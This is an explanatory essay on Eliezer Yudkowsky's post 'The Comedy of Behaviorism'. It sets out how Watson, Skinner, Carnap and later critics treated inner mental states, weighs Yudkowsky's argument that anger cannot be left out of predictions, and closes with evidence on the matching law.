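# Yudkowsky's "The Comedy of Behaviorism": denying inner states as a lesson for AI

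## The post and its place in Yudkowsky's writing

"The Comedy of Behaviorism" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 2 August 2008. *The third book of rationality* (2018) describes Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who works on the foundations of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can solve problems in any domain, and whose interest in human rationality grew largely out of that work. Overcoming Bias was a group blog about errors in human judgment, written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and took his old posts with him, so most people now read the essay there.

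The essay is about behaviorists, psychologists who, in Yudkowsky's telling, noticed that nobody can see a thought or an emotion and concluded that science should ignore both, or even that neither exists. Yudkowsky thinks this was silly even by the standards of its time. The idea that a man is angry helps people predict what he will do next, and nobody should drop it without a replacement that predicts as well. But people make such predictions by using their own brains as a stand-in for the other person's, without knowing how anger works, and that ignorance matters a great deal to anyone who wants to build a mind.

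The essay opens with a joke in which the Columbia philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser hears out B. F. Skinner, the most famous behaviorist of the later twentieth century, and asks, "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphize people?" To anthropomorphize is to attribute human thoughts and feelings to something that isn't human, so the advice makes no sense when applied to people.

### Behaviorism and its rivals

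Behaviorism is a family of views on which psychology should study behavior and explain it without appeal to inner mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* introduces it, loosely, as an attitude. The loose description fits because behaviorists agreed much more about what to study than about what exists. Some only wanted scientists to avoid discussing minds, while John B. Watson, who founded the movement, at times went much further.

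Behaviorists explained behavior mainly through conditioning, a form of learning that comes in two kinds. In the first, a response comes to follow a stimulus because the stimulus has regularly been paired with something else, as when Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had come before food. In the second, a response becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences. Econlib gives the example of parents who stop giving attention to a child who won't sleep; after a while, the child usually sleeps. Yudkowsky's post mentions only the first kind, but Skinner built his psychology mostly on the second, so the post's remarks on reflexes are not a full account of what behaviorists had to work with.

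Yudkowsky partly excuses the behaviorists because they worked before computers and before anyone had a clear concept of information processing. The post claims that the alternative to behaviorism at the time was Freudian psychoanalysis, not scanning brains and testing hypotheses about specific algorithms. Psychoanalysis, which was both a theory and a therapy, traced behavior to unconscious wishes and conflicts that the analyst pieced together from dreams, slips of the tongue and free association. A scientist who wanted claims that an experiment could refute had reason to be unhappy with it.

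The other half of the excuse is substance dualism, the view that mind is a separate kind of stuff from physical matter. If "mind" means that, then saying a man's anger moved his fist means that something non-physical pushed a physical arm, which a materialist will reject. Yudkowsky answers that the mind seems special because the brain processes information, which is a physical activity, though different in style from smashing a brick with a hammer. This answer lets a materialist reject dualism and keep beliefs and intentions, which are otherwise easy to reject along with it.

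The excuse is fairly good for Watson. A later LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky, *Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans*, makes the same point with more sympathy, saying that Watson began some thirty years before the first computer, when information processing still looked like magic and most scientists did not realize it could be explained physically. The excuse works less well for Skinner, who lived until 1990 and published *About Behaviorism* in 1974, when computers were already common in universities.

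Yudkowsky's picture of the alternatives is also too narrow. *Behaviorism* (2009), an encyclopedia entry from the period, says Watson's founding manifesto was aimed at introspectionism, the attempt to study consciousness by experiment. Introspectionists trained observers to report on their own sensations and thoughts. When two laboratories got different reports, neither could show that the other was wrong, because each observer was the only witness. Restricting psychology to what several people can check therefore looks like a sensible response to a real failure, whether or not one accepts the further step of denying that there is anything to report on.

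The "cognitive revolution" of the 1950s and 1960s gave psychologists a new way to explain behavior. A computer is a physical machine, yet the natural way to explain its output is by its internal state, such as what it has stored and which step of a procedure it has reached. Psychologists began to propose similar inner processes for people and to test them through behavior. In a well-known 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. The time people took to answer rose steadily with the angle between the two figures, as if they were turning one of them in their heads at a constant speed. A strict behaviorist could accept all of these measurements, but the explanation relied on a process inside the subjects that nobody had observed.

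### A detour in a series about morality

The post is part of what readers call the Sequences. In *Original Sequences*, Bensinger describes these as essays that Yudkowsky wrote on the two blogs between 2006 and 2009, about half of them grouped by theme into named series.

In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about morality. He announced the subject on 20 June and reached his own theory on 29 July, in "The Meaning of Right". Several of the essays in between are about minds in general. "The Design Space of Minds-In-General" argues that the term "AI" covers an enormous range of possible minds, and "No Universally Compelling Arguments" argues that for any argument, some possible mind would fail to accept it. If moral arguments move people only because of mental machinery that humans happen to share, then a person developing a theory of morality first has to notice that machinery, which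 people are bad at doing.

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, from 30 July, Yudkowsky complains that the aliens of film and television are people in costume, and that their human minds are a worse fault than their human bodies. Even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century. He argues that our ancestors had to predict only human minds in detail, so humans evolved to do it by putting themselves in the other's place, a method he names "empathic inference". The method fails for a mind with different emotions, or with none. His example of the second case is natural selection, which builds complex machines without feeling anything. He reports that biologists have worked since the 1960s to stop colleagues from treating it as a person.

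He labels "The Comedy of Behaviorism" a follow-up to that essay, which was about people who see human minds where there are none. This post is about people who made the opposite mistake and refused to see minds in humans. A reader who took the first essay's lesson too far might well become a behaviorist.

*Detached Lever Fallacy* came between the two, on 31 July. Its title refers to a television captain who pries a lever off the bridge of a captured alien ship and installs it on his own, expecting his ship to dematerialize as the aliens' did. Yudkowsky thinks programmers did much the same when they typed statements such as "apple is-a fruit" into a database and expected a machine to know about apples. The word means something to human listeners because they already have the machinery for recognizing, holding and tasting the fruit. He then applies this to upbringing. An animal that grows a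 thick coat only in cold weather needs more built-in machinery than one that always grows it, because it also needs a sensor for cold and wiring from the sensor to the coat. Similarly, a child who turns out kind after a kind upbringing has a great deal of internal machinery that lets the upbringing have that effect, and an AI raised by loving parents would not have that machinery unless someone put it there.

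Yudkowsky does not connect this argument to behaviorism, but it applies directly to conditioning. Stimuli and rewards are visible and vary from case to case. The machinery that turns them into new behavior is hidden and much the same in everyone, so it is easy to leave out of an explanation of learning.

Yudkowsky published "No Logical Positivist I" on 4 August, two days after the behaviorism post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes logical positivism as the view that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the experiments or observations that would verify it. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chocolate cake that appears in the center of the sun and vanishes a second later. Nobody could ever check, but there either was a cake or there wasn't. The encyclopedia traces the philosophical branch of behaviorism, which translates talk about minds into talk about behavior, back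 to positivism. In *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a later discussion, readers objected that Yudkowsky had attacked a caricature. They said that positivists allowed logical deduction from general laws, and that general laws about the sun are enough to give the cake sentence a meaning. Readers of the behaviorism post had also accused him of attacking a straw man, and he answered them by adding a note at the end with his evidence from Watson.

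"Anthropomorphic Optimism", also from 4 August, returns to evolution and warns that clever arguments for why it ought to produce some pleasant result have no effect on what it produces. Yudkowsky returns to empathy in "Dreams of AI Design", from 27 August. He argues that a would-be designer can feel sure of how an AI will behave while making every prediction by empathy, and that the design will not work until the designer can reduce the mental parts to non-mental ones. This nearly restates the behaviorism post's aside on AI.

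"The Comedy of Behaviorism" is not in any of the named sequences in Bensinger's lists. The most obvious place for it would be Metaethics, but that list goes from "Interpersonal Morality" of 29 July to "Morality as Fixed Computation" of 8 August, skipping all eight posts in between. The 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* could also have included it, since its editors dropped some of the old essays and added others that had never been in a named sequence. However, the ebook's chapter summaries show no such essay in Book I. In the ebook, "Dreams of AI Design" directly follows "Detached Lever Fallacy", which was originally next to "The Comedy of Behaviorism".

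"The Comedy of Behaviorism" was never one of Yudkowsky's popular posts. On LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, it has a score of about 35. "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps", which he published eight days later, has 230.

Yudkowsky relies on essays in the named sequences without repeating their arguments, so a reader who hasn't read them will miss a fair amount. When he writes that the belief in someone's anger "pays its rent", he is using the standard from "Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)" that a belief should tell its holder what to expect, and that a belief that permits anything to happen should be discarded. His contrast between rainbows and gnomes comes from "Explaining vs. Explaining Away". Science explained the rainbow, which still exists, but showed that there were never any gnomes in the mine. "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence" is the title of an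 essay on why a view's having foolish supporters is no evidence that it is false. The mind may therefore exist even if Freud and the dualists talked nonsense about it.

### The 2012 rerun

In 2012, LessWrong members reread the old posts in order, with a new discussion thread for each. They reached *Humans in Funny Suits* on 18 July, and *Seq Rerun: The Comedy of Behaviorism* followed soon after. That thread includes a one-paragraph summary from the LessWrong wiki, which is probably the version of the argument most casual readers have seen. According to the summary, behaviorists thought it unscientific to talk about minds or emotions because one can observe behavior but not anger, yet empathy lets people correctly predict many kinds of behavior that Pavlovian conditioning can't account for.

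That summary covers about half of the post. Yudkowsky spends much of the essay on what is wrong with empathy, but the summary alone would suggest that he is simply defending it against the behaviorists. He argues that predicting another mind by empathy is not the same as understanding it, and that hypotheses of this kind "cannot qualify as final theories". The summary also omits his test for when to discard a concept, which is that one's predictions must be just as accurate without it. It leaves out AI as well. The post reports that Yudkowsky and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, made it a rule to say "magical" for any mental operation they did not know exactly how to compute.

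The post drew mixed comments. One reader thought it conflicted with a then-recent LessWrong post praising positive reinforcement, and wondered whether Yudkowsky still stood by his 2008 analysis. Another attributed the familiar jibes at behaviorism to a mid-century fight between behavioral and cognitive scientists for control of psychology departments.

One reader recalled that later behaviorists did allow hidden variables in their models, provided that nobody claimed to know what the variables were. For example, a punch in the nose switches on a variable called X, and X makes a punch or a kick in return more likely. The reader thought this approach might even suit someone building an AI, who would then not be tempted to assume that a variable works like anger because it is labeled "anger". Somebody replied that it is very hard to predict what X will do unless you know that it stands for anger.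 Both had a point, which the summary leaves out. The label helps a person predict what X will do because the person already has experience of anger, but it would not help the machine.

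## What the behaviorists denied

Yudkowsky distinguishes behaviorists who denied that thoughts exist from "less radical" ones who only wanted scientists to stop talking about the mind. Behaviorists held at least two other positions, one of which Yudkowsky mentions only in parentheses and the other he omits.

Each position treats the sentence "He hit back because he was angry" differently. Someone who denies that mental states exist has to call it false. A methodological behaviorist may think it true but keeps it out of psychology, because only the man can check whether he is angry. A radical behaviorist agrees that he was angry but rejects the "because", holding that the anger and the punch are both things his body did, and that what happened to him earlier has to explain both. A logical behaviorist claims that "he was angry" describes the man's body and how it tends to react, and that one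 could in principle restate it in those terms.

### "There is no mind"

One reader called the post's picture of behaviorism a straw man, saying that behaviorists only thought that thinking was hard to measure. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he could tell, Skinner had denied the mind. When another reader pointed him to an account of radical behaviorism, he dropped that claim and said that the extreme version seemed to be Watson's, but he still saw no sign that the post had attacked a straw man. Secondary sources contradicted each other, so he looked for Watson's own words and found a 1928 essay in which Watson writes that "there is no mind". He then added a note to the post.

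The quotation persuaded at least one critic that Yudkowsky was right about Watson. This reader had argued that behaviorism is a method, and that behaviorists neither assert nor deny an angry feeling behind angry behavior because they can't test either claim. After seeing the quotation, the reader added that Skinner usually gets blamed for what Watson said. Another reader thought the evidence against Watson was ample but saw nothing in it about the other behaviorists of his time.

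One reader made a better objection, that Watson used "mind" to mean a spirit or soul and was only saying that psychology comes down to physiology. Yudkowsky replied that this wouldn't be an argument against Freud. Watson had concluded that there can be no "festering spot" in the unconscious because there is no mind for it to be in. Yudkowsky seems to have meant that the absence of a soul wouldn't rule one out.

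Watson's full essay, *The Unconscious of the Behaviorist*, supports the reader. It opens with Watson's account of how Freud arrived at his theory. Pathologists had found nothing wrong in the brains of many mental patients. Watson writes that Freud already accepted the mind as "an entity distinct from the body" and, as a physician, was used to looking for diseased parts, so he put the disease in the mind. Two sentences before "there is no mind", Watson denies that there is any "observable separate entity called mind". He thought Freud believed in such an entity, so he saw denying it as an argument against Freud. The argument is bad, because Freud's claims about repression could be true of a purely physical brain, but Yudkowsky was wrong to treat its badness as evidence that Watson meant something else.

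Watson took the same position a year later in *Behaviorism: The Modern Note in Psychology*, his side of a debate with the psychologist William McDougall. The students of Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first psychological laboratory, had boasted of a science without a soul. Watson thought they had only replaced the word "soul" with "consciousness". He reported that behaviorists had dropped terms such as desire, thinking and emotion "as they were originally defined", which leaves room for redefining them.

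Watson kept some mental terms but gave them new meanings. In the 1928 essay, he redefined consciousness as silent talk with oneself and the unconscious as everything a person has no words for. He describes an inventor who lies in the dark at night, fitting springs and levers together in words before trying them in wood or steel. In Watson's account, this planning guides what the inventor's hands do later. He did not deny anger either, which is Yudkowsky's main example. According to Moore's *John B. Watson's Classical S–R Behaviorism* (2017), Watson counted rage among three basic emotional responses of infants and thought that restricting a baby's movements produced it. He also wanted schools to teach children to spot anger in themselves. But he rejected the idea that anger was anything more than the bodily reaction. Yudkowsky is therefore unfair even to Watson when he quips that if it is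 good to deny phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off), "it is not twice as good to also deny anger."

Watson went further than denying souls. A reader who searched his 1930 book *Behaviorism* found him asking whether the dressmaker Patou has a picture in his mind of a gown he is about to make. Watson answers that he does not, or he wouldn't waste his time making it up. Someone can claim to picture a gown without claiming to have a soul, but Watson still says that person is mistaken. The accusation of denying whatever is hard to observe seems fair to me on mental images, or at least much fairer than it is on anger.

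Karl Lashley, who had worked with Watson on conditioning, sorted the views of his fellow behaviorists in *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness* (1923). He found that most often they held that conscious experience exists but cannot be studied scientifically, a position he called "methodological behaviorism". Watson had started there. His 1913 manifesto, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, declared introspection inessential to psychology and proposed that psychologists stop investigating states of consciousness. Lashley quotes him confessing that he did not know whether anything purely mental would be left over. By 1923, Lashley thought that Watson had moved to outright denial. His evidence included a remark that behaviorists ignore mental states in the way that chemists ignore alchemy.

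Yudkowsky guessed correctly that Watson grew more extreme over time, but his sentence "The behaviorists said, 'There is no mind'" attributes Watson's later view to all behaviorists.

Lashley himself preferred the denial. He wrote that a behaviorist who denies consciousness accepts the phenomena that led people to believe in it and rejects only the inference that they are a special kind of existence which physical science can't describe. Some fellow behaviorists had argued that consciousness doesn't exist because nobody needs it to explain behavior. Lashley answered that Jupiter's gravity is real even though it is irrelevant to the physiology of digestion. He held that behaviorists had to account for the supposed facts of consciousness, as well as for behavior, before they could dismiss consciousness. Lashley published this 85 years before Yudkowsky stated a similar rule, that one may discard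 a concept only if one's predictions stay as accurate without it.

### Skinner's private events

*What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner* (Strapasson and Morris, 2026) includes the first publication of a lecture that Skinner gave in 1979. He said the idea that science can only deal with events that two people can observe came from the logical positivists. Methodological behaviorists concluded that mental life exists but scientists can't deal with it. Skinner disagreed. He told the audience that what a person notices about his own body matters, and that "to leave it out is a great mistake." People can learn fairly reliable words for what goes on inside them, even though their teachers can't see it. For example, a parent who sees a child bang a knee can supply the word "hurts". On Skinner's account, such words describe states of the body.

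In the same lecture, Skinner agreed with someone's earlier claim that Watson had no visual imagery, and added that neither did he or anyone in the room. He accepted that people can see things with their eyes closed, but doubted that they do it by looking at an inner picture. He told a story about the painter Whistler, who kept the model in the basement and moved his students' canvases up the building until they were painting on the fifth floor. The students learned to see the model from five floors up, and Skinner held that there was no image anywhere until they put one on the canvas. This was hardly a denial of the obvious, since cognitive scientists later argued for decades over whether mental imagery involves anything like a picture.

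Skinner made a separate case against mental causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Behaviorism* quotes him as writing in 1953 that the objection to inner states "is not that they do not exist", but that they are irrelevant to the kind of analysis he wanted. He counted thinking and feeling as behavior, so explaining a punch by anger meant explaining one behavior by another, which then needed its own explanation. He thought the only solution was to trace behavior back to the environment. But a spark can cause a fire even though something else caused the spark. Skinner's argument shows that an explanation that stops at anger is incomplete, not that anger explains nothing. Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, also prominent behaviorists, did not accept his view of inner explanations.

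Skinner sometimes took a stronger position on whether mental things exist. In "Behaviorism at Fifty", excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 8*, he writes that a radical behaviorism "denies the existence of a mental world". A defender can take this to mean a nonphysical world, which fits his view in *About Behaviorism* that what people observe in introspection is their own body. But the reason he gives is that people who claim to study the mental world talk about behavior in ways that conflict with experimental analysis, and that has no bearing on whether the mental world exists. I think Yudkowsky had some basis for his first impression of Skinner, although he was right to withdraw it.

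Inconsistent labels made the argument in the post's comments worse. The encyclopedia classes Skinner as a methodological behaviorist, among other things, because he studied behavior and not inner processing. Skinner himself used "methodological behaviorist" for people he disagreed with.

### Carnap's translations

The logical behaviorists were mostly philosophers, and their claim was about meaning. Rudolf Carnap argued in "Psychology in Physical Language", from the early 1930s, that any statement in psychology could be translated into the language of physics. "Mr. A is excited", for instance, would become a statement about things like his pulse, his agitated movements and how he would respond if questioned. Carl Hempel made a similar claim about every meaningful statement in psychology.

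A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Carnap's article doesn't limit "behavior" to what an onlooker can see, so the firing of neurons would count too. On this reading, Carnap was claiming that psychology will eventually reduce to physics, which Yudkowsky also believes. Carnap's examples focus on pulses and shouting because nobody in the 1930s could say much about neurons.

The usual objection to logical behaviorism differs from Yudkowsky's. The encyclopedia's current *Behaviorism* gives the example of believing that one has a dental appointment at two o'clock. This belief could be translated as a tendency to turn up at two, but a person who has it will only turn up if he also wants to keep the appointment, and wanting is another mental state. Translating "wants" brings up beliefs again. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace mental words one at a time, but it doesn't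 mean Carnap denied that anger exists, since an accurate translation of "he is angry" would predict exactly as much as the original.

### Alexander's defense of the ban

Scott Alexander, a regular writer on LessWrong at the time, replied to Yudkowsky in 2011 with *Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans*. He grants that behaviorism began crudely but defends what it became. Suppose Wanda runs away from a wasp. Anyone who accepts "she felt scared" as an explanation will probably stop asking questions, when they could investigate her past encounters with wasps. (Alexander describes those encounters as "negatively reinforced", which isn't how Skinner used the term. Negative reinforcement makes a response more frequent by removing something unpleasant, so it would apply to Wanda's running.) If Wanda insists that she ran because she was scared, Alexander sees no need to defer to her, because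 she has special access only to one output of the process that made her run, not to the process itself.

He compares the better behaviorists to people playing Rationalist Taboo, a LessWrong exercise in which players must make a point without using some key word. For half a century these behaviorists banned "want", "feel" and "decide" from their own work, which forced them to look for real explanations. The comparison also helps explain Skinner's phrase "mental behavior". Skinner could discuss thoughts freely as long as he did the extra work of explaining them.

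Alexander then takes up the joke about anthropomorphizing people. Yudkowsky's post attributes it to Morgenbesser without a source, and a later reader reported that, as far as they could tell, the exchange never happened. If it did, Skinner was an odd target, since he was the behaviorist who objected to leaving private events out. Alexander thinks the joke, meant as a jab, contains good advice. Saying "the snow prefers cold weather" ends any curiosity about why it snows in winter, and saying "she has an overly emotional personality" can likewise end curiosity about why a person acts as she does. One of Alexander's readers added that anthropomorphizing a thing means assuming it acts like our naive model of a human, which we already know is wrong about humans.

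I find this persuasive as a defense of banning the words, but less so as a defense of replacing them with a history of rewards and punishments, as Skinner did. Taboo doesn't require that replacement. A step-by-step description of how Wanda's brain registers a threat and starts her legs moving would also obey the ban, and it's the sort of explanation Yudkowsky wants. His rule of saying "magical" for any mental operation he couldn't compute had much the same purpose as the behaviorists' ban.

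Alexander doesn't insist on that either. He thinks the philosophy became obsolete once experimenters found more direct ways to measure what happens inside the mind, while the findings passed into cognitive science as reinforcement learning, which many researchers believe underlies everything from motor coordination to social behavior. He likes the idea Skinner built around it, "selection by consequences". Evolution keeps the traits that help organisms reproduce, but it is far too slow to teach specific skills such as formatting a citation, so it produced animals whose behaviors survive or die out according to their results. In the comments Alexander admits that he cares more about reinforcement learning than about ignoring mental events, and that his later posts will mostly be about mental events, so by then he has given up most of the doctrine that Yudkowsky attacked.

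### Anti-mentalism today

Skinner's successors, who call themselves behavior analysts, no longer need much defense against the charge that they deny thoughts. *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* (2018) describes Skinner's school as fully accepting private events such as thoughts and feelings, and calls it doubtful that anybody still holds Watson's views. The current dispute is over anti-mentalism, the refusal to explain behavior by inner mental causes. Moore (2013) quotes an opponent of anti-mentalism, the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that mental states cause behavior and therefore cannot be identical with it.

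Zilio and Lazzeri (2025), who are sympathetic to radical behaviorism, critically examine the six reasons Skinner gave in *About Behaviorism* for preferring his explanations to mentalistic ones in *Fragilidades epistemológicas do antimentalismo e uma possível saída na teoria comportamental*. Skinner himself conceded that simplicity does not decide the matter. He also claimed that behaviorists can change behavior directly, while nobody has ever directly changed a mental trait. Zilio and Lazzeri answer that behaviorists change behavior only indirectly, by changing the environment and watching what follows, as a cognitive psychologist does when setting people a memory task. Skinner also asserted that when evidence about a person's past is missing, guesses about that past are more useful than guesses about feelings, but he gave no clear reason.

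Skinner did not claim that his kind of explanation was clearly better for prediction, the one test that Yudkowsky calls "key". He allowed that the choice between the two kinds of explanation is harder if the aim is only to predict behavior. Zilio and Lazzeri agree, noting that knowing somebody is depressed helps predict how he will behave at a party, and knowing the capacity of working memory helps predict how people will do on a memory test.

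Zilio and Lazzeri would rather base anti-mentalism on a theory of what minds are. They think a mind consists of patterns of behavior in a changing relation with the environment, rather than an inner thing that causes behavior. They also want behavior analysts to stop claiming that only their explanations are adequate. John Staddon, another critic within the behaviorist tradition, agrees with Watson that introspection reveals little about the causes of behavior. But he thinks Skinner's objection to theoretical entities that nobody can directly observe hindered behaviorism and let the rest of psychology slide back into mentalism.

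Yudkowsky's charge of denying the mind applies to Watson only after about 1920, and mostly for what he wrote about images and consciousness. It does not apply to Skinner or Carnap, and it applies to the methodological behaviorists only in the milder form that Yudkowsky himself gives it, that they banned a useful subject. His demand for equally good predictions applies more widely, to Skinner as much as to Watson, because anyone who tells psychologists to leave anger out of their explanations, whether or not he believes in it, should offer something that predicts a punch as well as anger does.

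## The argument that anger cannot be left out

Yudkowsky uses an imagined experiment to argue that behaviorists had no such replacement. A confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenter, punches a research subject in the nose, and the subject punches back. A behaviorist can say that past experience conditioned the subject to punch whoever punches him. Someone who thinks the subject is angry would also expect him to punch back, so the result doesn't yet favor either explanation.

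If the experimenter ties the subject's hands behind his back, people who think he is angry and wants revenge will expect him to kick, trip or bite the confederate. It would also make sense to them if he waited two months and then made a phone call that brought the confederate's wife and girlfriend to the same hotel. They would expect him to take a kind of revenge he had never seen before, if offered it. None of these predictions follow from a learned link between a blow to the nose and a swing of the fist.

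Yudkowsky doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. People who suppose that the subject is angry can predict many kinds of retaliation, including new ones.
2. Conditioning, without any inner state, predicts only the responses that the subject has already learned.
3. Nobody should discard a concept unless their predictions stay just as accurate without it.
4. So psychologists should not discard anger.

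Premise 3 justifies keeping a concept only until somebody finds a better one, so the argument doesn't establish what anger is, or even that "anger" names one thing in the brain. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries using epicycles, circles riding on other circles, even though no planet moves that way.

### Conditioned to take revenge

Premise 2 is the weakest. It is true of Pavlov's kind of conditioning, but Skinner grouped responses by their effects, so he would count a rat pressing a lever with its nose as doing the same thing as a rat using its paw. If a man has been rewarded for hurting attackers, a follower of Skinner can expect him to find another way to do it when his hands are tied. Skinner's 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior* even describes an angry man as someone more likely than usual to strike or insult people and less likely to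 help them.

Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that the subject was simply conditioned to take revenge. He answers that unless you can write a program that works out complex acts of revenge, you are using your own mind to decide what counts as revenge, and calling the behavior "conditioned" only obscures this.

The answer is a good one. An electrical switch can detect whether a rat has pressed a lever, but no switch could identify an act as revenge. The call to the hotel sounds much like a call to book a room. It is revenge only because the wife didn't know about the girlfriend, the confederate will suffer when the wife finds out, and the caller knew both of these things. A behaviorist who puts the call in the same class as a kick has used beliefs and feelings to classify it.

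However, Yudkowsky admits that his own prediction depends on the observer's mind in the same way. The behaviorist who talks about conditioned revenge and the neighbor who talks about anger will both use their own minds to predict the same acts, but Yudkowsky complains that only the neighbor is open about doing so.

Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner avoids this difficulty. In a 1959 review, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Behaviorism* recounts, Chomsky pointed out that children of four or five can produce and understand an almost limitless number of sentences they have never heard. As in the tied-hands problem, the behavior goes beyond anything the person has been rewarded for, but here linguists can write explicit rules for building sentences and check them against what speakers accept. Chomsky also concluded that the basic grammar is innate. One can reject that further claim and still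 agree that the child must have something more inside than a record of past rewards.

One of Yudkowsky's readers correctly objected that the post leaves out half of Skinner's theory, since Skinner thought behavior came from evolved physiology as well as conditioning. In *About Behaviorism* he wrote that an organism behaves as it does because of its current structure, most of which people can't observe through introspection. He also held that "something is done today which affects the behavior of the organism tomorrow", and that neuroscientists would find out what it is.

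But a follower of Skinner who uses this to explain the phone call has conceded most of Yudkowsky's point. The punch must have caused a change in the subject's body that lasted two months and made him more likely to harm the confederate. Yudkowsky, who thinks the mind is a physical process, could call that change anger. Skinner would still object that the change itself needs explaining and that the subject may describe it badly, but neither objection is a reason to leave it out of the explanation.

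### Explaining too much, and explaining in a circle

Another reader asked whether the post commits a fallacy that Yudkowsky had warned against. If a kick, a bite and a phone call all happen "because he's angry", anger might explain any behavior. In an essay republished on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that someone who is equally good at explaining any outcome has "zero knowledge". His example is a metal plate next to a radiator. If "because of heat conduction" would explain why the side near the radiator feels cooler just as well as why it feels warmer, you learn nothing about the plate from the phrase.

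Anger passes this test, at least in the short run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an angry man has a 50% chance of harming the confederate within the hour and a 2% chance of doing him a favor, while a calm man's chances are 5% and 10%. Seeing a man harm the confederate should then multiply your odds that he is angry by ten (50 divided by 5), and seeing him do a favor should divide them by five. If angry and calm men were equally likely to do each thing, the odds would never change and the word "anger" would be useless. Nobody could have predicted the hotel in particular, but a hypothesis can allow many outcomes and still rule out many more.

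The two-month delay is more of a problem, because if the subject shakes hands and goes home, someone who believes he is angry can keep saying he is biding his time for as long as nothing happens. According to the *Rationality* summaries, the remedy in Yudkowsky's essay "Fake Causality" is to write the prediction down in advance, because people easily mistake a theory fitted to an event for one that predicted it. In the post's example, Yudkowsky instead lists the revenges and then says that anger predicts them all.

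One reader raised a different objection, that explaining an attack by anger is circular. We say the man is lashing out because he's enraged, but we know he's enraged only because he's lashing out. The reader argued that since we can only infer inner states from behavior, they can't add any predictive power.

The exchange is circular if the attack is the only evidence of anger, but in Yudkowsky's example the observer also saw the man being punched. The observer infers anger from that, and perhaps from the man's first swing, and then predicts other things he will do later. A doctor similarly infers measles from a fever and a cough and then predicts a rash.

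Skinner had a more careful version of the complaint. He pictured a chain from the environment to the inner state to the behavior. If each link determines the next, there must be a law relating the environment directly to the behavior, and the psychologist can leave out the inner state. This is correct as mathematics. If *s* = *f*(*e*) and *b* = *g*(*s*), then *b* = *g*(*f*(*e*)), which does not contain *s*.

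In practice, though, psychologists have to discover these laws, and including anger as the middle link saves them a lot of work. Suppose there are ten provocations, such as a punch, an insult or a theft, and ten ways of getting even. A psychologist who leaves out anger has a hundred connections to learn, while one who includes it has only twenty, ten from provocations to anger and ten from anger to revenge. An eleventh provocation then adds only one more. This is why people can predict acts of revenge that neither they nor the subject has met before.

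Behaviorists may also be reasoning in a circle. An Econlib post asks how they know that attention is a reward for a child, or a carrot for a donkey, and answers that they rely on common sense about what people and animals like. The post quotes the psychologist Edwin Locke, who has an imaginary behaviorist define a reinforcer as an event that makes a response more likely and then refuse to discuss why it does. Commenters replied that this is simply an operational definition, in which something counts as a reward if trying it makes the behavior more frequent. Another commenter agreed in theory but said that in practice nobody runs endless tests on a mouse before assuming it likes mouse food.

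In *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, Taylor, Tevis and Morris (2026) tested which kinds of play would reward particular children with developmental disabilities by showing each child pairs of short clips of different games and counting which ones the child picked. But the list of games came mostly from interviews with clinicians who knew the child. Behaviorists can avoid circular reasoning by finding that something is rewarding in one setting and using that finding to predict behavior in another. People who believe in anger can avoid it in the same way.

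Sometimes an experimenter can't tell which behavior a reward or punishment has affected without knowing how the subject interpreted it. One Econlib commenter tells an old joke about a mother who follows a behaviorist's advice to punish swearing immediately. When one of her sons asks her to pass the goddam Cheerios, she knocks him off his chair. She then asks his brother what he wants. He thinks the punishment was for asking for Cheerios, so he tells her, with a swear word of his own, that he doesn't want them.

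### What the matching law predicts

A commenter on Alexander's *Behaviorism* defended the behaviorists' record by claiming that their most popular models of choice behavior, such as the matching law, consistently account for about 95% of the variance in experiments. If that is right, behaviorists have at least one theory that predicts very well without mentioning a mind.

The matching law, which Richard Herrnstein first put into figures, describes how animals divide their responses between two options that pay off at different rates. They roughly match the payoffs. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* gives the example of an option that supplies 75% of the rewards and draws about 70–75% of the responses. The general form of the law is

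log(B₁/B₂) = *a* log(R₁/R₂) + log *b*

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of responding to the two options and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reward. The number *a* measures sensitivity to reward. At 1 the matching is exact, and at 0 the rewards make no difference. The number *b* allows for a bias toward one option for some other reason, such as a liking for the left-hand side. Researchers report how well the line fits as R², the share of the variation in choices that it accounts for.

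For animals in the standard experiment, the defender is about right. Taylor and colleagues put *a* at about 0.8 and R² at 0.9 or more. They describe the early results with people as more variable, though later experimenters got better fits by adding signals and giving rewards more often. *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice* (1997), a reanalysis of 311 data sets from 25 studies, confirmed that people often deviate from the law and attributed this largely to the studies' methods.

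Other tasks give lower figures:

| Subjects and task | Sensitivity (*a*) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nonhuman animals, standard two-option experiments | about 0.8 | 0.9 or more |
| Human control group, choosing between two decks | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Uninjured rats, gambling task, fitted as a group | varied widely | 0.39 |

The second row comes from *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia* and the third from *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making*. If one option is rewarded three times as often as the other and there is no bias, a sensitivity of 0.8 means choosing the first option about 71% of the time, and a sensitivity of 0.37 means about 60%. In the rat study, some animals ignored the payoffs or preferred the worse option, so a single line for the whole group was bound to fit badly. The law did not describe the individual rats well either.

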